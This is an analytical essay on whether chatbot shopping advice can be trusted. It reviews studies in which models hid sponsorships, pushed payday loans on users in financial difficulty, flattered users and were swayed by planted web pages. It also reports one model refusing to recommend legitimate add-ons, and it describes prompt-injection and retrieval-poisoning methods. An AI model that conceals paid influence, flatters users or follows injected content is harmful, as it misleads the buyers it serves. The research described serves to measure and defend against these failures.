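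In one of these situations, a user asked to book a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one about 96% of the time. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an impartial assistant should have done this at most half the time.

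Models rarely left out the price, but across all the models, 65% of replies that raised the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight less often than almost any other model and never described it more favourably than the requested one, yet it left out the sponsorship in 98% of these replies. A model's willingness to recommend the cheaper flight is evidently not a sign that it will disclose a payment. A user who judged Claude only by its picks would have thought it quite independent and missed how rarely it disclosed the sponsorship.

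Grice's maxims are written for speakers with beliefs and intentions, which chatbots may not have. Wu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by applying the maxims to the replies. They check whether a reply contains a false claim or omits something the user needs, and neither check depends on what the model believes. This is enough for the buyer, because a missing price harms them whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

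The most worrying results concern harmful products. Wu and colleagues told models to promote lenders that charge extreme interest on short-term loans, then gave them a request for help from a user in financial difficulty. GPT-5.1 recommended such a loan 71% of the time. In Maier and colleagues' replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The replication counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the reply was a warning, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than two percentage points.

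Most of the models in these two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Both experiments also used a system prompt that openly mentioned the sponsors, and a model given only a list of "featured" products might respond differently.

### What a user can type

Maier and colleagues then added a short instruction to the user's own message, which Wu and colleagues had not tried. They tested four instructions, each at most about thirty tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

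| What the user added | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best. It cut GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero, while a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer cut them to 26%. The request for an independent adviser worked worst, perhaps because some models treated it as a role to play while still following the system prompt. All three AI judges gave similar results for the requests, so this finding is more reliable than the original percentages.

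Maier and colleagues think the table helps because it puts the prices side by side, which leaves less room for an instruction to "favour" someone. But the request for a table also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction did nearly as well without a table, so we can't tell how much the table contributed. A fairer test would ask for a table and then ask only "which do you recommend?"

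The difference matters for vacuum cleaners because the buyer may not want the cheapest. A buyer who asks for a table still has to say what matters, for example "compare noise, weight and suction on carpet, then pick the quietest one that can handle dog hair". That takes some knowledge of vacuum cleaners, which people often lack when they ask for a recommendation. But the buyer can check some of the table, such as the weight and price, against the makers' pages.

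The choice of which options go into a table can also bias it. In the flight experiment the prompt contained both flights, so the model could hardly leave one out. A shopping assistant that searches a shop's catalogue may never find the cheaper machine, and the buyer could not tell this from a neutral table of the five machines it did find. The buyer could look for a rival product elsewhere and ask the assistant to include it.

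None of the four instructions is likely to help the person in financial difficulty. Maier and colleagues tested them only on flights, and someone desperate for money is unlikely to think to ask for a comparison table. The researchers conclude that in such cases the protection has to come from how the developer trains the model.

### Biased questions

A sponsor can influence a recommendation without changing the part of the system that makes it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) studied this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had fixed priorities among three product features and a choice between two products. One AI model asked the shopper a single question, and a separate recommender chose a product from the shopper's answer without knowing who the sponsor was.

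Suppose vacuum A is quieter, vacuum B has stronger suction and both weigh the same. A's maker is the sponsor, so the assistant asks, "Which matters more to you, low noise or low weight?" A buyer who cares mostly about suction, a little about noise and hardly at all about weight will truthfully answer "low noise". The assistant then recommends A, a reasonable choice given that answer, though B would suit this buyer better. A buyer who cares mostly about noise would give the same answer and get the same recommendation, and A would be right for them. Nobody reading the two conversations could tell which buyer had received bad advice.

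In Li's 40 main cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after one that deliberately left out the rival's strength. The biased question led to a worse product for 12 shoppers and a better one for none. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the biased conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, although a separate check flagged the questions as one-sided.

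The effect appeared only when Li explicitly told the questioner to leave out the rival's strength. When the instruction merely mentioned that the platform benefited from one product and asked the model to remain helpful, no choices changed. A soft instruction was enough in the flight experiment, but the tasks and models were different. Li's shoppers and their priorities were also invented, and all the product categories had the same simple structure, so the 30-point difference can't be used to predict what happens in a real shop. The experiment does show that checking whether an answer follows from the conversation isn't enough. The vacuum cleaner buyer can avoid being steered this way by stating all their priorities at the start, or by asking which features the assistant hasn't asked about.

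Li reports that in another experiment, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom an AI shopping agent acts for. They conclude in their title that this assignment "induces sponsorship bias" in the recommendations. If so, a shop's assistant and a buyer's personal assistant could give different answers about the same two machines even if they ran on the same model.

### Planted web pages

People who write product descriptions and web pages can also sway a model without access to its instructions. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers attached misleading cues to the worse options in shopping, hiring and academic tasks. Even highly capable models sometimes chose those options.

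Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested the same weakness in models that search the web. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that called for a product or service recommendation, and gave them to 13 models. For each question, they also wrote pages promoting a particular product and put one or more of them among ten real search results. The pages never appeared on the web.

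Averaged over every kind of planted content, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the promoted product in 0% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Cheaper models often did worse than more expensive ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the product in 12.5% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen and colleagues point out that people who use a cheaper or free version of a chatbot may be getting weaker protection without knowing it.

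Text hidden from human readers had little effect on most models. Pages that looked like good evidence had a much larger effect. On average, models recommended the promoted product in 14.2% of cases after reading one page from a plausible but fake institution, and in 24.8% after reading several pages that seemed to agree independently. The figure rose to 37.2% when the pages also cited one another.

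Chen and colleagues then varied the number of pages promoting a product to Gemini 3 Flash. The model recommended the product in 39% of cases after one page, 55% after two seemingly separate pages and 77% after three. Repeating a single source several times or moving the pages up or down the results made almost no difference. They ran this experiment only on Gemini 3 Flash, which is particularly vulnerable, so other models may respond differently.

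Gemini 3 Flash ignored mere repetition and gave more weight to agreement between different sources, which is reasonable if the sources are independent. Its mistake was to treat them as independent when one seller could have written all three pages. The buyer has the same problem and sees even less, because the chatbot may summarise the pages as "reviewers agree that A is best". Opening two or three of the links can help the buyer see whether different people appear to have tested the machine.

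The resistant models avoided being misled in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified results that looked coordinated and based its answer on the rest. The GPT models seemed to search less and rely more on what they had learned in training, which makes them harder to mislead but slower to pick up changes, such as A's maker fitting a weaker motor.

Models that resist planted pages can also refuse to give useful recommendations. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to all ten, but once the researchers planted several pages that agreed with one another, it recommended a fictional add-on every time. Because a model that recommends nothing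 also avoids bad recommendations, Claude's perfect score on planted products is less impressive in this area.

Counting only outright recommendations also understates the planted pages' influence. Even when models did not recommend the promoted product, their answers sometimes moved noticeably towards it. This happened in 15% of such cases when the pages cited one another. Asking a chatbot to check its own answer may not help much. In the consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own corrupted answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, whereas a separate model that did not know about the planted pages rated them at 0.30. A buyer who wants a second opinion would do better to paste the answer into a different chatbot, although the two may share some mistakes.

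These percentages apply only once the promoter has got its pages into the top ten results, which is often hard, so they don't measure how often a buyer will encounter the problem. One of the tested models, GPT-5.4-mini, also judged all the answers, though a model from another company agreed with its verdicts on a sample. A defensive prompt telling models to scrutinise their sources reduced the problem without solving it. The rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

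### Praise for whatever the user proposes

Users can unintentionally bias the recommendations they receive. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, but the tendency is not confined to that update. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven models protected the user's self-image much more than people did when giving advice. When the researchers described moral conflicts to the models from each side in turn, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

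If a model would have supported either side of a dispute, its support has a likelihood ratio of one and is not evidence of who was right. Similarly, when a buyer asks "I'm thinking of getting A, is that a good choice?" and is told that A is excellent, the answer is not evidence that A is better than B if the model would have said the same had the buyer asked about B instead.

A model's praise is usually at least weak evidence that a plan is good, because most models sometimes object. Suppose a model praises 95% of good plans and 85% of bad ones. Its praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it should raise someone's estimate that a plan is good from 50% to 53%. The model criticises only 5% of good plans and 15% of bad ones, so its criticism should lower that estimate from 50% to 25%. A flatterer's objections deserve attention because they go against its tendency to praise, just as a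 shop assistant's recommendation of the cheaper machine goes against the incentive to sell the expensive one.

Buyers can reduce the flattery by not revealing what they hope to hear. They can describe the flat and the dog and ask for the best machine, instead of asking whether A is a good choice. Someone who has written a business plan can present it as a stranger's, or ask for the three most serious problems with it. Asking for three problems introduces its own bias, because the model will find three even if the plan is excellent. It is more informative to ask the model to compare the plan with another one without saying who wrote either, then ask again with the order reversed.

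### What a model says about itself

A recommendation often includes claims about the recommender, such as "I prefer A" or "I'm confident about this". Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sets two conditions for treating such a statement as evidence of what it reports. The reference condition is that "I" must refer to the system that produced the statement. The causation condition is that the state it describes must have helped produce it. A recording of someone saying that it is raining has the same words as a live report, but today's weather didn't help produce them, so the listener learns nothing about it.

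Šekrst examined statements about consciousness from two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Šekrst could trace where the statements came from because the developers have published the training text and copies of the models saved at different stages of training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of text on which Pythia learned to predict words. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a similar but more recent collection for OLMo 2, and about 2,664 times per billion in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers then used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

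The models' behaviour followed the same pattern. Before the assistant training, they almost never spoke as an AI. The smaller Pythia model generated 42,500 passages, of which only 62 contained an AI describing itself in the first person, and Šekrst judged all 62 accidental. The "I" usually belonged to some human character, so these statements failed the reference condition. The example dialogues taught OLMo 2 to speak as an AI by default. Later training towards answers that people had preferred halved how often it claimed to be conscious when asked directly.

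The finished model still gave different answers depending on how Šekrst put the question. It said no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. Removing the invisible markers that show whose turn it is to speak made most of the trained behaviour disappear. Telling the model beforehand that it had no inner life raised its rate of denial from 58.8% to 92%, which looks more like agreement with the user than a report about itself.

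Šekrst concludes that neither the models' claims to be conscious nor their denials are evidence about whether they are. Quoting a chatbot's fear of being switched off as evidence is therefore the same mistake as quoting its assurance that nobody is there. Šekrst argues that nobody has shown that these models meet the causation condition, but does not say that meeting it is impossible.

People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, so a learned phrase can still be a true report. We have separate evidence that people's reports depend on their states. For instance, reports of pain change systematically with the strength of the stimulus. A model could pass a similar test if researchers identified one of its internal states without relying on what it says, changed that state while keeping the prompt the same, and saw its statement change to match. Šekrst cites a 2025 experiment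 in which Jack Lindsey inserted concepts into the internal activity of Anthropic's models. Under favourable conditions, some of the models correctly reported the inserted concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. These reports were unreliable, but the experiment shows that such a test can be run.

A trained statement can also be informative if the people who trained the model knew the facts. A developer that builds a chatbot without web access can train it to say "I can't look up current prices", and users can learn from this much as they learn from a label on a box, by relying on the developer's knowledge of its product. This doesn't apply to claims about consciousness, since no developer knows whether its model is conscious, but it does apply to many practical claims that shoppers care about.

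Šekrst studied models with at most 1.4 billion adjustable parameters, far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, so the findings may not carry over. Developers of larger models also train them differently. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave, asks Claude to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious. Šekrst notes that this uncertainty would then be as much a trained policy as OLMo 2's denials.

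"I prefer A" raises a milder form of the same problem. To count as a report, it would have to depend on something in the model that ranks A above B. The buyer can look for signs of this by asking in several ways and checking whether the model still says it prefers A. But the buyer mainly wants to know about the vacuum cleaners. For "A is better", the causation condition amounts to asking whether the source would have made the claim if it were false, which is the test that Jill's orca report failed. A model could pass that test without having any preference, and it could also have a genuine preference for A that has nothing to do with suction.

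Anthropic draws a similar conclusion about the constitution it trains Claude on. The constitution says that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. Claude would probably endorse a somewhat worse constitution if Anthropic had trained it on that one. Anthropic also says it wants to know where Claude disagrees, and disagreement would be more informative because the training pushes toward agreement.

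## Observation and surveys of chatbots in use

Researchers can write a sponsor into a model's instructions to see how the model responds, but this doesn't show how often real shoppers encounter such a chatbot. To learn that, they have to ask public chatbots ordinary questions and record the answers. They usually can't find out why a chatbot gave a particular answer, because the companies don't publish everything that goes into its answers.

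### The same shopping questions, asked three times

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied chatbots' shopping advice in September 2026. They searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations and found 2,528 requests for commercial advice. From these they chose 117 general questions about physical products, typically about eight words long, and kept the users' own spelling. They sent each question three times to the ChatGPT website, the Gemini website, the developer interfaces of both, and Google Search, which sometimes adds an AI Overview. They used Dutch internet addresses, without logging in and with no earlier conversation. Of 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response. Google Search produced a usable AI Overview in only 134 of 351 attempts.

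The researchers then compared a language model's judgements with those of human annotators before using the model to classify the answers. The table covers the three consumer services' answers that named a product or brand.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls some product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user something to narrow the choice | 82% | 94% | 97% |
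| Average overlap between two product lists for the same question | 18% | 29% | 42% |

All three services answered the same kinds of question, so the gap between 79% and 2% probably comes from how the companies built them. A buyer who gets "my pick is A" from ChatGPT and a list of options from Gemini shouldn't conclude that ChatGPT has found a clearer winner. The phrase would be informative if ChatGPT used it only when one product stood out, but that is unlikely to be the case for four out of five shopping questions.

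ChatGPT also often recommends a product before the buyer has explained what they need. If 79% of its answers state a preference and 82% include a question for the user, at least 61% do both. A good shop assistant would ask about the buyer's floors and dog before recommending anything. The buyer would do better to answer the question and treat the next reply as the recommendation.

The wording changed between attempts. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service, one of the three answers differed from the other two in whether it called any product "best". For 21% of questions, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in some answers but not in others.

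The products changed more. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of products on both lists by the number of different products across the two, so two lists of five with two products in common would score 2 out of 8, or 25%. Lists from separate ChatGPT requests overlapped about as little with each other as with lists from Google's AI Overviews.

This measure counts every product in an answer, and most ChatGPT answers group products into categories. ChatGPT's first choice may therefore be steadier than the alternatives listed with it, but the audit did not test this. Even so, "my pick is A" seems closer to one draw from a range of plausible answers than to a settled judgement.

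### Sources on and off the screen

When asked the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average 5.4% of the websites they displayed, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none. ChatGPT relied most on magazines and review sites, especially TechRadar and Tom's Guide. Reddit appeared in 35% of the AI Overviews that showed sources, and YouTube in 30%.

A buyer who asks both ChatGPT and Gemini still can't treat their answers as independent, because the sites displayed are not necessarily the ones that shaped the answers. Gemini's citations also covered a median of 39% of the text, and about a fifth of ChatGPT's answers displayed no source.

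The audit also compared each chatbot's website with its developer interface by sending the same question to both within a fraction of a second. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT shared 12.0% of their displayed sites, and the two versions of Gemini shared 14.8%. ChatGPT's developer interface showed more manufacturers' sites, and its consumer website showed more technology magazines.

These figures are less dramatic given how much the sources vary within a single service. Two attempts on the ChatGPT website shared only 26.0% of their sites, and two on Gemini 29.8%. Switching to the developer interface therefore roughly halved an overlap that was already small. The researchers made this comparison only for sources, so the developer interface might still recommend much the same vacuum cleaners. However, they point out that most earlier research on models as shopping advisers used developer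 interfaces and questions written by researchers. Percentages from such research may not match what a buyer sees.

The audit's sample was also narrow, because the people in the two collections were more interested in technology than the general public and the researchers left out very specific questions. A logged-in user with a long history might get steadier advice, or advice that flatters them more.

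### Where chatbots carry advertising

The audit did not measure advertising, and its visits to ChatGPT would have been a poor way to look for it. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced ads for logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and it began testing them in the United States on 9 February. At first only a few brands took part, each committing at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

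Advertising then spread quickly. By 31 August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August.

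Most ads have appeared below the answer, but OpenAI is trying other places. In October it tested ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt, as Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*. In September it began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场* (2026). The name suggests that these agents speak for the sponsor. If so, buyers would know whose interest lay behind a recommendation such as "my pick is A", as long as the sponsor's name stayed visible.

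Microsoft put ads in its Copilot assistant before OpenAI did. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google can place ads above, below and, in some countries, inside its AI Overviews, and that Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads on its other platforms. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, described a single answer with four sponsored placements in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Adegbola (2026) reports in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* that Google is now preparing these ads and plans to use the conversation to detect when someone wants to buy something.

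### How often ads appear

In their August 2026 study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads from 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, or about three ads per hundred conversations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, citing the same study, give a higher rate of 10% to 14% of sessions when the user asked for a product recommendation.

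SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking such ads, found many more. It submitted 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July and saw an ad on 25.94% of them (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). Other marketing firms have published their own counts, including Evertune in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, Similarweb in *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* and Writesonic in *ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight* (Garg, 2026). *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by Adthena.

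| Who counted | What they counted | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | All conversations | About 3% |
| Adthena, in Rijo | US queries | 4.47% |
| Lurie and colleagues | Sessions asking for product recommendations | 10–14% |
| Evertune | Responses on many subjects | About 13% |
| SE Ranking, in Deda | US commercial prompts, 23 July | 25.94% |
| Similarweb | US desktop conversations, June | About 26% |
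| Writesonic, in Garg | US responses to prompts its customers track, 26 May | 47.7% |

The choice of prompts explains part of the difference between Lurie's study and SE Ranking's. SE Ranking used only prompts with a commercial purpose, such as "best dating apps for serious relationship", while Lurie's lower figure covers all the conversations. Comparing SE Ranking's 26% with Lurie's 10–14% is fairer, but a gap remains.

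The date of data collection probably matters too. Garg found that ads were almost absent until 26 May, when the ad rate across all countries jumped from 0.03% to 14.12% in a day. A study that spanned the jump would average the two periods, whereas SE Ranking collected all its data on one day in July.

Any count of ads also depends on which users the researchers imitate. Lurie and colleagues found that simulated users with lower incomes saw more ads. The odds of seeing one were 2% lower for every extra $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, an account with a median income $50,000 higher would have about 36% of the odds. The researchers don't know the cause, and it need not be deliberate targeting.

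Finally, the studies use different denominators. A conversation may contain one answer or twenty, so a rate per conversation can't be compared directly with a rate per answer. SE Ranking also benefits if ads seem too common for companies to ignore. That interest can't fully explain the differences between the figures, since Adthena, another marketing firm, published one of the lowest.

Adthena's figure doesn't fit SE Ranking's even after allowing for the mix of questions. Retail accounted for 24% of Adthena's queries and 39% of its ads, which comes to an ad on roughly 7% of retail queries if each answer had at most one. Some of those queries may have been about shops without any intent to buy, but the example shows that a count can depend heavily on its list of prompts. For the vacuum cleaner buyer, who is using a free American account, a fair guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of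 shopping answers carry an ad. Evertune found one on 17.8% of responses about home and garden.

### Whether the money reaches the answer

SE Ranking also checked whether the advertiser appeared in the answer above the ad. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. Google's AI Mode cited the advertiser's website in 11.53%. Lurie and colleagues likewise found that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers.

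In experiments where a system prompt names a sponsor, many models recommend it. SE Ranking's observations suggest that ChatGPT's advertising did not generally work that way in mid-2026, but they don't prove it, because SE Ranking had no comparison. If brands that don't advertise appeared in 1% of similar answers, the 4% for advertisers would look suspicious. If they appeared in 10%, advertisers would seem less likely to be mentioned than other brands. About one ad in seven was no more closely related to its prompt than a random ad would have been, so those advertisers had no reason to appear in the answer. A better test would check whether ChatGPT recommended the same brands more often after they began to pay.

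### Ads that only the machine reads

An advertiser can also influence the answer through the tools used by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. Many agents call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A shopping agent might send "quiet vacuum cleaner for a small flat" to a price-comparison tool and base its recommendation on the list it gets back. If the company behind the tool has added a paid item to that list, the agent receives an advertisement that the buyer may never see.

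In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads in November 2026. They contacted every publicly traceable server they could find, and 101,363 answered without a password. Of these, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. The researchers examined 6,499 ads that the tools returned. Only 9.3% carried an explicit label such as "Sponsored". Another 42.2% had no label, advertiser's name, reason for their selection or mention of a commercial relationship, and were not separated from the unpaid results. About 65% of the links hid their destination.

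So a developer could keep every sponsor out of its own instructions and its model could still recommend a paid product, with no way to tell that anyone had paid. The damage depends on the kind of ad. Most of the ads that the researchers could classify, 2,954 of them, were affiliate links, which earn the tool's owner a commission if the user buys. The linked product might have been on the list anyway. Only 197 were paid placements, which can change which products the agent chooses from.

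The 0.57% figure is a share of servers, not of recommendations, so a busy shopping tool counts the same as one that nobody uses. The researchers could not inspect another 159,724 servers that did not give them open access. They also did not study what agents did with the tools' replies, so how often these ads change what an agent tells its user remains unknown. They propose that every paid item should carry a machine-readable mark, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model wrote.

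### Advice without a sales pitch

Chatbots that recommend products rarely try to close a sale. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, distinguishes an adviser, who helps buyers compare options and leaves them free to buy nothing, from a seller, who also leads suitable buyers towards a purchase. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that tracks for its customers how brands appear in AI answers, and the paper cites favourable results for a commercial sales agent called Javo. Tannenbaum therefore has some interest in showing that ordinary chatbots sell badly.

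The main evidence comes from conversations with OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025. A program searched the first replies to 279 apparent purchase requests for certain phrases. Recommending phrases such as "best option" appeared in 22.6% of replies, qualifying phrases such as "it depends" in 39.1%, and phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo" in none. In a stricter set of 56 requests, in which people plainly wanted to buy, the figures were 42.9%, 57.1% and zero.

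These numbers seem to clash with the audit's finding that ChatGPT states a preference in 79% of answers. But the audit tested a newer system, counted only answers that named a product, and used a language model that could recognise a preference in any wording. Tannenbaum's looser set also included requests for books and films. The two studies agree reasonably well that ChatGPT gives opinions about products without pressing anyone to order.

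A buyer may take the lack of a sales pitch as a sign that a chatbot is independent, but this is weak evidence. A model can leave out "add to cart" and still favor a brand because its training data included a lot of that brand's advertising.

Tannenbaum also gave a small model the same facts about invented products and instructed it to act as either a sales representative or a general assistant. It proposed a concrete next step in all five cases as a sales representative and in two as a general assistant. In both roles, it clearly chose the right product in three of the five cases. Five cases can't establish much, but they illustrate how an instruction to sell could make the advice pushier without making it better.

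### What people say about trust

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to companies, found that 20% of consumers "completely trust" AI tools such as ChatGPT. According to EMARKETER's *Trust in AI recommendations gives challenger brands a new path to credibility*, the figure was the same for expert advice and 19% for recommendations from friends and family. EMARKETER sells research to marketers, and its article urges brands to supply AI systems with product information. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, their countries, or the exact wording of the question.

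These numbers don't establish the headline claim that people trust AI as much as their friends, because they compare only the people who gave the strongest answer. The figures would still match if most of the other four-fifths trusted their friends somewhat and distrusted chatbots.

Suppose one survey finds that 20% of people completely trust AI, and another finds that 95% of shoppers check elsewhere before buying a brand they don't know. Both could be right. If both figures held for the same 100 people, at least 15 of the 20 who completely trust AI would also check elsewhere. For them, "completely trust" would not mean "buy without looking". Someone may trust a chatbot to produce a good shortlist and still read three reviews before paying 300 dollars.

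The second question also describes a harder case. People who say they trust AI may be thinking of recipes or phones from famous makers, whereas an unfamiliar brand raises doubts about whether the company will honour its guarantee. People can also check a chatbot's answer without offending anyone, so they could easily check chatbots more than friends even if they trust both equally.

People may also overstate how carefully they shop. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment as evidence that users can rely too much on a chatbot's advice even when it is wrong. To learn whether people check that advice, researchers would have to watch what shoppers open between the recommendation and the purchase.

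Estimates of how much people use chatbots for shopping depend on whether they count people or conversations. In the Boston Consulting Group survey, 31% of consumers had used AI in a purchase during the past year, up from 10% in 2025. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found in 2025 that product and service recommendations made up only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations. Someone who asked about a vacuum cleaner once and had 300 conversations about other things that year would count as a user in the survey, but only one of their 301 conversations would count as a product recommendation.

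The survey also found that 70% of "AI loyalists", who already use AI for at least half of their purchases, buy on AI recommendations. They presumably use it that often because they like the results, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a first-time user will do.

### Whether the recommended products were good

Neither the audit nor the surveys measured whether A is a good vacuum cleaner, which is what a buyer mainly wants to know. If a dozen machines would suit the flat equally well, a chatbot can name different ones each time without doing any harm, whereas a stable recommendation may only repeat a mediocre best-seller.

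To judge quality, auditors would need a standard that doesn't come from a chatbot. A consumer organisation's laboratory tests could supply one for suction and noise. The auditors could count how often ChatGPT's first choice did better in those tests than the shop's best-selling machine at the same price, which many buyers would have chosen without ChatGPT. They should ask the questions before the organisation publishes its results, because a chatbot could score well by finding the results online, and its score would then reveal little about its advice on untested products.

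Laboratory tests can't show whether a machine suits a particular buyer, flat and dog, so the auditors would have to ask buyers several months later whether they had kept the machine and would buy it again. They would also need to assign each buyer a source of advice at random, because people who consult chatbots may differ from people who ask a friend or a shop assistant.

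## Laws, cases and company commitments

A chatbot loses nothing if the vacuum cleaner it recommends turns out badly, but the company that runs it can lose customers, be sued or be fined. These risks can partly make up for the chatbot's lack of a stake if they give the company a reason to improve the recommendations. Whether they do depends on what the company would be punished for, how much it would lose, and how likely anyone is to notice.

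### American rules on endorsements

The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business conduct. The Guides are not binding law, but the FTC can take action against a company that ignores them if it believes the company has broken the Act. Under the Guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion. If an advertisement presents someone as a user of the product, that person must really use it. Advertisers must also disclose any payment that the audience would not expect and that might affect how much weight it gives the endorsement.

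Since 2023 the Guides have also covered endorsers that do not exist, because an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". In the notice that adopted this wording, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the FTC explains that the wording covers virtual influencers as well as fake reviewers. One example involves a dog with its own social media account, whose owner receives a year's worth of coupons for free dog food and a request to feature the brand.

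An AI influencer may have no opinions, so it is hard to say what its honest opinion would be. The rule about actual use is easier to apply. If A's maker has the influencer say "I love using it", the advertisement breaks the rule, because the influencer has never used A. The rule might not apply to a plainly fictional character, since the Guides don't count an obviously fictional scene of two shoppers discussing detergent as an endorsement.

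An unpaid ChatGPT recommendation of product A becomes an endorsement only if A's maker uses it in advertising, and the maker is then liable if the quotation misleads people. The maker may not quote an endorser out of context. If it asked ChatGPT ten times, got A three times and printed one of those answers as ChatGPT's verdict, the quotation would seem to distort what ChatGPT says, though the Guides don't discuss this case. Advertisers must also have good reason to believe that an expert or celebrity still holds the opinion they quote. A maker that treated ChatGPT as an expert could check by asking again, but ChatGPT might well recommend B instead.

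The Guides are strictest when payment determines a recommendation. In one example, a website that ranks wireless headphones takes money from manufacturers for higher places. The FTC considers this deceptive even if the website discloses the payments. Disclosure is enough if the website only earns commissions through affiliate links and these don't affect the ranking. By analogy, an operator that took money from A's maker to have its model recommend A would be deceiving buyers even if it labeled the answer "Sponsored". The experiments on disclosure support this strictness, since the label removed only about a sixth of the persuasive chatbot's influence on book choices.

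Praise from a shop's own assistant, however, may not be an endorsement at all, because buyers probably know that the assistant speaks for the shop, like the announcer in a drug company's advertisement. The shop could still break the FTC's 2024 rule on fake reviews, which forbids a business to pass off a website or "entity" it controls as a source of independent opinions about products like its own. A shop that called its assistant "your independent vacuum expert" would seem to do this.

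The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) was mainly a response to reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. An ordinary chatbot answer is not a consumer review under the rule, because a review must come from a real or supposed consumer and appear on a site that collects reviews. But the rule applies if A's maker uses a language model to write 100 reviews by imaginary dog owners. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for companies it suspects of breaking the rule, mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each review counted as a violation, the maker could owe about $5.3 million. The rule indirectly protects people who ask chatbots for advice, since chatbots draw on online reviews.

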